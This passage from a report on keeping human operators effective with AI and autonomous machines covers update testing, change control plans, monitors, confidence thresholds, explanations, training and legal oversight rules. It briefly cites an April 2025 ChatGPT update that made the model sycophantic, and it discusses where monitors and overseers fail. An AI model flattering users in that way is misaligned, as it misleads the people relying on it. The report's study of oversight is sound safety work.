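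The same 200 tests would probably miss a rarer fault, such as one that causes a failure once in 1,000 uses. Repeating the full original test programme after every update would be safer, but few makers that update every month could afford it. Sparrow and colleagues expect regression testing of autonomous systems never to end, although they think spot checks may sometimes be enough. They also recommend keeping the results of past rounds, because a long record gives some idea of how stable the software is.

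Another approach is to run the new version alongside the old one without letting it affect anything. In 200 ordinary cases with yes-or-no answers, the two versions in the fog example would disagree about 16 times, ten in fog and six in rain. People would need to find the right answer for only those 16 cases to learn how the versions differ. The comparison would not reveal errors that both versions make, but those are not new to the operator.

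### Approving changes in advance

The FDA lets makers change a medical device without a new application for each change if it has authorised a plan for those changes in advance. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a maker can submit this plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes, explains how the maker will develop, test and install them, and assesses their likely effects. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) suggests that such plans will be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve.

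Healthcare Dive reports that a plan can cover only changes that are specific, that the maker can test, and that keep the device within its intended use. The maker should also state whether the changes will happen automatically and whether they will be the same on every device or vary by clinic. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some modifications still require a new submission.

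Such a plan can only stop the failures it tests for. If the plan for the fog machine allowed any update that didn't lower overall accuracy, the new version would pass easily. A plan that also forbade a fall of more than two points in any listed condition would stop it only if rain were listed. Small changes can also add up. If each version may be two points worse in rain than the one before, five updates could take the machine's accuracy in rain from 100 to 90 per cent without breaking the rule, so the plan should also compare each version with the original.

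According to the law firm King & Spalding, the FDA says a device's labelling should state that the device has an authorised plan. After a change, the maker should update the labelling to explain what it changed, how it made the change and how it will inform users. ChatGPT's users got less information than this in April 2025. But reading about a change doesn't give users practice with the changed device, and a rule that makes updates easier will probably also make them more frequent. Bansal and colleagues doubt that makers can rely on retraining users, partly because experts can't keep returning for lessons and partly because it is often impossible to summarise how an AI's errors have changed in terms that people can understand.

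### The cost of forbidding change

All these controls delay repairs as well as harmful changes. After the 737 MAX crashes, it would have been absurd to leave MCAS unchanged just to keep earlier tests valid. OpenAI's return to the old GPT-4o was also a change to a deployed system, and a rule requiring months of testing first would have left the sycophantic version in use during that time.

If people use a machine a million times a year and it fails once in 1,000 uses because of a fault its maker knows how to fix, leaving it unchanged would mean 1,000 failures a year. If the fix would remove that fault but has a one-in-20 chance of introducing a new one that is twice as common, the expected number of failures is 2,000 / 20, or 100 a year, and fewer if the maker notices the new fault and restores the old version. On these figures the maker should clearly release the fix, unless the new fault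 could do far more harm per failure than the old one.

The fix has a smaller advantage if we count the team's failures and not just the machine's. Operators who have worked with the old fault for years may catch 85 per cent of the failures it causes, which leaves 150 a year. If they catch none of the failures from a new fault, the expected number after the fix is still 100. The fix remains the better choice, but its advantage falls from ten to one to three to two, and a slightly riskier fix would not be worth releasing. Bansal and colleagues observe that developers optimise almost exclusively for the AI's performance, so developers are likely to count only the machine's failures.

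## What helps operators when the failures cannot all be listed?

Makers and employers can help operators without first finding every failure. Some methods, such as a manual's warning that the machine does badly in fog, work only for failures that somebody has already identified. Others can help with unforeseen failures because they respond to something many failures share, such as an unfamiliar input or an aircraft flying too low.

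### Operating limits and monitors

The most direct method is to use a machine only where there is good evidence that it works, as Waymo did when it paused its motorway service. Limiting its use this way also makes testing easier. In the example with 20 conditions of five values each, restricting ten of the conditions to two values cuts the number of combinations by a factor of about 9,500. That still leaves ten billion combinations, so the machine may well have untested failures within its limits.

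Limits on a machine protect people only if somebody notices when the machine exceeds them. A monitor is a program that watches for this and then warns the operator, hands over control or stops the machine. It works best when a simple instrument can measure whether the machine is within the limit. For example, a monitor needs little more than a clock to enforce one rule in the US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. Sparrow and colleagues report that the directive required a weapon to stop or ask the operator if it could not finish an attack in the time its commander intended.

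A monitor that measures wind and visibility will miss any condition that nobody thought to list, such as the number of days since someone switched the device on. Engineers can also build monitors that compare each input with the data the machine was trained on and raise an alarm if it looks unfamiliar, but unfamiliar inputs can be hard to detect. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues trained networks on small photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image was. When they tested the networks on photographs of house numbers, which looked nothing like the training images, the networks assigned higher probabilities to these than to the animals and vehicles. Researchers have since found methods that avoid this mistake, but a new monitor can still miss other unfamiliar inputs.

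False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose a machine is outside its limits in 1 per cent of cases, and the monitor detects 95 per cent of these but also raises an alarm in 5 per cent of ordinary cases. In 10,000 cases the monitor will raise 95 true alarms and 495 false ones. An operator who finds that about five alarms in six are false will probably start to ignore them.

Sparrow and colleagues mention research on a third kind of monitor, which records how a program's outputs relate to its inputs over time. Such a monitor might reveal that a machine has started to behave differently even though every input looks ordinary. None of these monitors helps when a machine makes a familiar kind of mistake on a familiar kind of input.

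### Stated confidence and handing over

A machine that estimates its own confidence can hand over the cases it is least sure of, which researchers call abstention. Suppose that on a given case the machine is right with probability p and the operator with probability q. An error costs C whoever makes it, and a handover costs h in the operator's time. The expected cost is (1 − p)C if the machine keeps the case and (1 − q)C + h if it doesn't, so the machine should hand over when

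p < q − h/C

If the operator is right 85 per cent of the time and a handover is a twentieth as bad as an error, the machine should hand over any case it is less than 80 per cent likely to get right.

The value of q must be the operator's accuracy on the cases in question. If the operator is right only half the time in fog, the threshold for foggy cases is 45 per cent, and a machine that is also right half the time should keep them. A maker who sets one threshold for all conditions will send operators many cases on which they are no more accurate than the machine.

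The rule also needs a good estimate of p. Language models can estimate it well, but later training may make them worse at it. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI compared the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers with how often those answers were right. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points before training on human feedback and 7.4 points afterwards. Models have changed a lot since then, but one of the 2026 studies described earlier still found datasets on which an AI's confidence was much the same whether it was right or wrong. Makers therefore need to measure how well confidence matches accuracy for each task and each version of a model.

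Poor confidence estimates matter because people act on them. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites studies in which people relied less on a language model that conveyed uncertainty. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) cites work in which confident wording made people rely on a model more. People can learn to correct for an overconfident machine, but only if they find out when it was wrong.

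A machine's reported confidence is least dependable in unfamiliar cases, where operators need it most. In *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, Marusich, Files and colleagues distinguish uncertainty that comes from the data, such as a blurred image, from uncertainty that comes from the model. A network may handle the first well and the second badly. For example, a network trained only to tell trucks from cars must divide 100 per cent between "truck" and "car" for any image. It may label a combine harvester "truck" with 97 per cent confidence, because a harvester looks much more like a truck than a car.

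An ordinary calibration check is unlikely to reveal that a network is overconfident on unfamiliar cases. Suppose the network's output has a confidence of 97 per cent for every case in a large group, and it is right in 97 per cent of the familiar cases but only half of the unfamiliar ones. If one case in 1,000 is unfamiliar, the network's accuracy for the whole group will be about a twentieth of a percentage point below 97 per cent.

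### Explanations and transparency

An explanation might let the operator judge a case even when the machine's confidence is wrong. An experiment often cited for this used RoboLeader, a software agent that helps one person manage several robotic vehicles. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, asked 60 people to guide a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated town while watching for enemies and answering their commander's questions. RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes over three half-hour missions, and six were wrong. The commander's messages contained the information participants needed to spot the wrong ones.

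One group of 20 saw only the suggestion. A second group also saw the reason for it, such as dense fog on the current route. The third saw the reason and how many hours old the information was.

| What RoboLeader showed | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | Correct decisions (of 18) | Trust score (12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 14.1 | 58.6 |
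| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 15.7 | 54.4 |
| Suggestion, reason and age | 2.65 | 0.75 | 14.7 | 61.6 |

Giving the reason for a suggestion cut the number of wrong suggestions that people accepted by about two thirds, but adding the age of the information reversed most of this improvement. The differences in overall score are less certain, and chance could explain the gap between the second and third groups. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 12, so all three groups did better than the agent alone. The group that caught the most errors also trusted RoboLeader least, which seems reasonable because the agent was wrong a third of the time.

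It is less clear why the extra information hurt. Wright and colleagues think it was ambiguous, since participants had to decide whether a four-hour-old report of fog still mattered. In a separate analysis of eye movements, *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (2017), they concluded that the third group was more likely overwhelmed than complacent. Ambiguity seems the better explanation, because the third group reported less frustration and time pressure than the second, and the workload measures in the main report did not differ reliably between the groups.

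The result also depended on what else people knew. In a second experiment, participants could see possible dangers on the suggested route as well as on their current one, and RoboLeader's reasons then made little difference to how many wrong suggestions they accepted. So designers cannot simply copy a "medium transparency" setting from one machine to another. Sparrow and colleagues recommend testing each system repeatedly to find the right amount of information, because too much can clutter the display and overload the operator.

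Later research on explanations is less encouraging. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* cites several studies in which explanations alone did not reduce over-reliance, and others in which they increased it, possibly because explanations make a model seem more trustworthy. A language model's explanation is also text generated by the same model, so it can be fluent and persuasive without describing how the model reached its answer.

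*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research that may reconcile these results. Explanations stopped people from accepting wrong advice only if they made checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. For example, if a program draws its route through a maze, anyone can see whether the line crosses a wall. A paragraph on why the program prefers that route would take longer to read and be weaker evidence that the route works. RoboLeader's reasons may have worked because participants could quickly compare them with the commander's messages.

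More reliance on an aid can be a good result. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, told some participants in a simulated ship-navigation task beforehand which features of the situation an imperfect aid took into account. These participants followed its advice more and did better. Such information can help with failures that nobody has listed, because an operator who knows that the aid does not account for currents can work out when that will matter.

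### Practising failures

Operators of a reliable machine may not see it fail for years, but an instructor can make a simulated one fail every few minutes. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who experienced rare failures of the aid during training later checked more of the data behind its advice than the others did. But the experiment was small, and Bahner and colleagues warn that such training may not be enough to stop people from following a wrong diagnosis.

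A habit of checking should help with any wrong diagnosis, including kinds that nobody practised, while practice in one failure may help only with that failure. Landman and colleagues (2018), in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, gave 20 airline pilots simulator practice with control problems. Half practised in a predictable order, while the other half faced varied problems without knowing what was coming. The second group did better in a later surprise test. This supports using surprise in training, but a simulator can only reproduce failures that its makers understand. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS left out the stall warning and the conflicting instruments that the pilots later faced.

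Employers can also plant errors in ordinary work. Airport security services use software that occasionally adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and then shows the screener a message that it was a test. Employers could similarly plant wrong answers in the output of a medical or legal AI and then reveal them to the operator. This would give operators the frequent, prompt feedback that they rarely get from reliable machines.

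However, planted errors make the machine seem less reliable than it is. If the machine is wrong once in 1,000 cases and the employer plants an error in every hundredth case, the operator will meet 11 times as many errors as the machine makes. That may keep the operator alert but make them trust the machine too little, unless the employer reports the two kinds of error separately. The method also works only where missing a planted error does no harm, so it cannot be used in a moving car.

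### Making operators judge first

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, divides the usual remedies for over-reliance into two groups. Those in the first group, confidence figures and explanations, are meant to help people understand the machine. Those in the second make people consider the evidence for themselves, so they can help even if nobody knows where the machine fails.

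Marusich and colleagues describe three ways software can present its recommendation: after asking for the operator's decision, after a delay, or only on request. They cite an experiment in visual search, a task much like reading medical scans, in which people missed fewer targets when they searched the image themselves before seeing the computer's suggestions.

The best-known test of such prompts is *To Trust or to Think* by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). In it, 199 people chose how to make meals healthier with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. People followed its wrong advice less often with the prompts than with ordinary explanations, though the prompts mainly helped those who enjoy effortful thinking. People also liked the most effective designs least, so an employer who chooses software based on staff preference may reject the most effective version.

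Judging first also takes time. Suppose an operator handles 300 cases a day, the machine is wrong in 1 per cent of them, and judging each case first takes an extra 40 seconds. If this lets the operator catch a further 30 per cent of the machine's errors, it will prevent about one error a day but add three hours and twenty minutes of work. The extra time is worthwhile if the error is a missed tumour, but not if it is a misfiled invoice.

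Designers can reduce the work by asking for a judgement only in some cases, but if they choose only low-confidence cases, they will miss the confident errors. Choosing some cases at random takes more work but gives every kind of failure, known or not, a chance of being found.

On long jobs, making operators do the task themselves first may defeat its own purpose, because an operator who has already written the program does not need an agent to write it. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* notes that most such research concerns choices between right and wrong answers, whereas people who use AI to write want to work without interruption. A more practical version for long jobs is to have operators write down, before seeing the result, what a correct result must contain or which tests it must pass.

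### Estimating trust while people work

Software could also try to detect when an operator trusts the machine too much and step in only then. This might help because Marusich and colleagues report that people's trust often lags behind changes in a system's reliability and adjusts less as they gain experience. They also cite evidence that well-timed cues can reduce the lag.

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that tries to detect when a user trusts it too much or too little. It keeps two running scores between 0 and 1. The machine score M estimates how trustworthy the chatbot is, and the human score H estimates how much the user trusts it. H depends mostly on whether the user accepts the chatbot's answers, and less on the user's ratings. The software reports over-trust when H exceeds M by more than a threshold, and under-trust when M exceeds H by the same margin.

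Fifteen people used the chatbot for a total of 144 steps in hiring, financial or legal tasks. A researcher sometimes secretly inserted flaws into the chatbot's answers or had it correct itself, and adjusted M to match. H did not change in 16 of the 25 degradations that Ding and colleagues recorded. People either missed the flaw or noticed it without changing their decisions and ratings.

In one legal session, the user began with H at 0.66 and M at 0.93, so the software reported under-trust before the user had seen any answers. M started that high because the researchers had taken it from the language model's score on a general-knowledge exam, a poor measure of its legal work. Later H rose to 0.88, and a second inserted flaw lowered M to 0.49. The gap of 0.38 was less alarming than it looked, because M changes before the user sees the flawed answer and H changes only afterwards. At the next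 step, H fell to 0.65.

The thresholds did not work as Ding and colleagues intended. They chose the strictest one for legal tasks because mistakes there seemed most serious, but legal tasks triggered the fewest interventions. Overall, the software called for intervention at 72 per cent of steps. Its standard response to over-trust was a message that began "Please verify the output carefully". When used alone, this message left H unchanged on 21 of 26 occasions.

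Correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap in all six cases of over-trust, but users may not have become more careful. The researcher counted each correction as evidence in the chatbot's favour, which raised M and could have narrowed the gap by itself. Ding and colleagues present the study as a test of their software, not of people, and it could hardly be more than that with 15 participants and a researcher choosing when to intervene.

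A larger problem with this approach is that M falls only when somebody knows the machine has got worse. In the experiment, the researcher knew because they had inserted the flaw. In ordinary use, an undetected failure would leave M high, and the software would classify an operator who rightly became suspicious as trusting the machine too little. It might then show its message for under-trust, which tells people they can rely on the system. Software that could detect the failure could just report it, and a trust estimate would add only a guess at whether the operator had noticed.

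### Releasing slowly and sharing reports

Some failures will appear only in use, so makers can try to find them while few people are exposed. Suppose people use a product a million times a day and an update introduces a fault that causes a failure once in 10,000 uses. If everyone gets the update at once, the fault will cause about 700 failures in the first week. If 1 per cent of users get it first, it will cause about seven. If users report one failure in five, the maker still has a 75 per cent chance of receiving at least one report that week.

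A limited trial can reveal failures that nobody imagined, but only if users recognise them as failures. The small group who tried OpenAI's sycophantic update before its release, for example, seemed to like it. The first users and their conditions must also resemble those that follow, because a year of trials in Phoenix will not show how a car handles snow.

Sharing a report of a failure can spare other operators the same surprise. Reports are especially useful for machines that share a design, because they also share its failures. An operator in one hospital who sees an AI misread a certain type of scan has learned something about every copy of that version. If the copies keep learning in use, they will diverge, and the report will become less relevant to the others.

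The best-known system for confidential reporting is in aviation. Since 1976, NASA has collected reports from American pilots, controllers and others for the aviation regulator. Because people have good reasons to keep quiet about their own mistakes, NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and people who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

A report of a failure is useful only if it describes what the next operator will see. The log entry before the first 737 MAX crash was incomplete and did not do this. Reports can also help people who would exploit the failure, so an army that tells all its radar operators about a blind spot has to keep the enemy from finding out.

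### Can the human be the safeguard?

Most of these methods assume that a well-equipped operator can catch the machine's errors, and laws and military rules often do too. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system.

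These requirements do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026 for systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit and law enforcement, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has mainly given itself more time.

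Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that high-risk systems in use before these dates will generally fall under the Act only if their makers significantly change the design afterwards. This spares makers from rebuilding old products, but it also gives them a reason to avoid large changes, including ones that would make a system easier to oversee.

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires designs for autonomous weapons to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used, and a 2023 revision kept this standard. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) explains that the United States avoided the word "control" because it might imply that a person must direct the weapon constantly. An American delegation told other governments that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each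 strike exercises little judgment, and that automation can sometimes carry out human judgment better. On this view, people exercise much of their judgment earlier, when they design and test the weapon and decide where to use it.

The directive may be changing. A presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg News story. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries the same story, reports that targeting doctrine revised in April describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. A Pentagon official said a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes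 that people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is, which makes it hard to say which weapons need this judgement.

Similar rules are spreading to other work. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since September 2026, a person has had to review and approve any change AI makes to the Pentagon's safety-critical software.

#### Ben Green's objection

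In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies call for. He thinks the policies can therefore do harm by making it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and then blame the person who was supposed to catch the errors.

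Much of the evidence on complacency and automation bias supports him. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes research that found human-AI teams often do worse than the AI alone. In the RoboLeader experiment, people who saw only the suggestions accepted more than half of the wrong ones. The Tempe crash also fits his point about blame, since investigators ranked the operator's distraction above Uber's poor supervision.

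But the same RoboLeader experiment shows that people's ability to oversee a machine depends on the conditions. Participants rejected about 46 per cent of the wrong suggestions when these came without a reason and 81 per cent when they came with one. A supporter of oversight could reasonably conclude that governments should improve the conditions for it instead of giving up on it.

Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should be able to review both. He does not want governments simply to remove the human. Agencies could get some of the evidence that oversight works by planting errors. If reviewers catch all of 30 planted errors, the rule of three puts their miss rate for errors of that kind below about 10 per cent. The test does not measure how often they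 miss kinds of error that nobody thought to plant, and reviewers who know they are being tested will probably be more careful than usual.

Overseers also do more than catch errors. A person can listen to someone whose loan application the software has rejected, consider facts that are not in the data, and take responsibility for the decision. These are good reasons to involve people, but only if the person has the time and authority to change the outcome. None of these tasks requires noticing a rare failure within seconds, which is the task people do worst.

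### When the operator misses the failure

Designers can accept that operators will miss some failures and try to limit the harm those failures do. Suppose a machine fails in 1 per cent of cases and its operator catches a fifth of the failures, so 0.8 per cent of cases go wrong. Training the operator to catch half of the failures would cut this to 0.5 per cent. A separate backup that stops 90 per cent of the failures the operator misses would cut it to 0.08 per cent. Even if the backup made the operator stop looking altogether, only 0.1 per cent of cases would go wrong.

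The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have a backup of this kind. A computer compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain, and pulls the aircraft up at the last moment if the pilot hasn't. A video that became public in 2016 shows it saving a trainee who had passed out in a turn. The system works regardless of why the aircraft is about to hit the ground, so it can protect against causes that nobody has listed. Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber switched off, could have served as a similar backup in Tempe.

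Designers of software agents can limit what an undetected error can affect. An agent can work on a copy of a database, spend only a small sum without approval, or have its messages held for an hour so somebody can cancel them. When Anthropic cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations, it prevented every harmful form submission during those evaluations, including kinds its instructions had never mentioned.

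Backups can fail too. One faulty sensor was enough to trigger MCAS, which also acted without waiting for the pilots. A backup should therefore use different sensors and software from the machine it protects, and engineers have to test what happens when it acts by mistake. The F-16's designers had to make sure that its backup would not take control from a pilot who was flying low on purpose.

Some situations also have no safe default. A driverless car can often pull over, but an airliner cannot stop in the air. The Patriot crew killed friendly airmen by firing, but holding fire would have risked their own lives. Outside information to check the software's warning against would have helped them more than a rule requiring human judgement.
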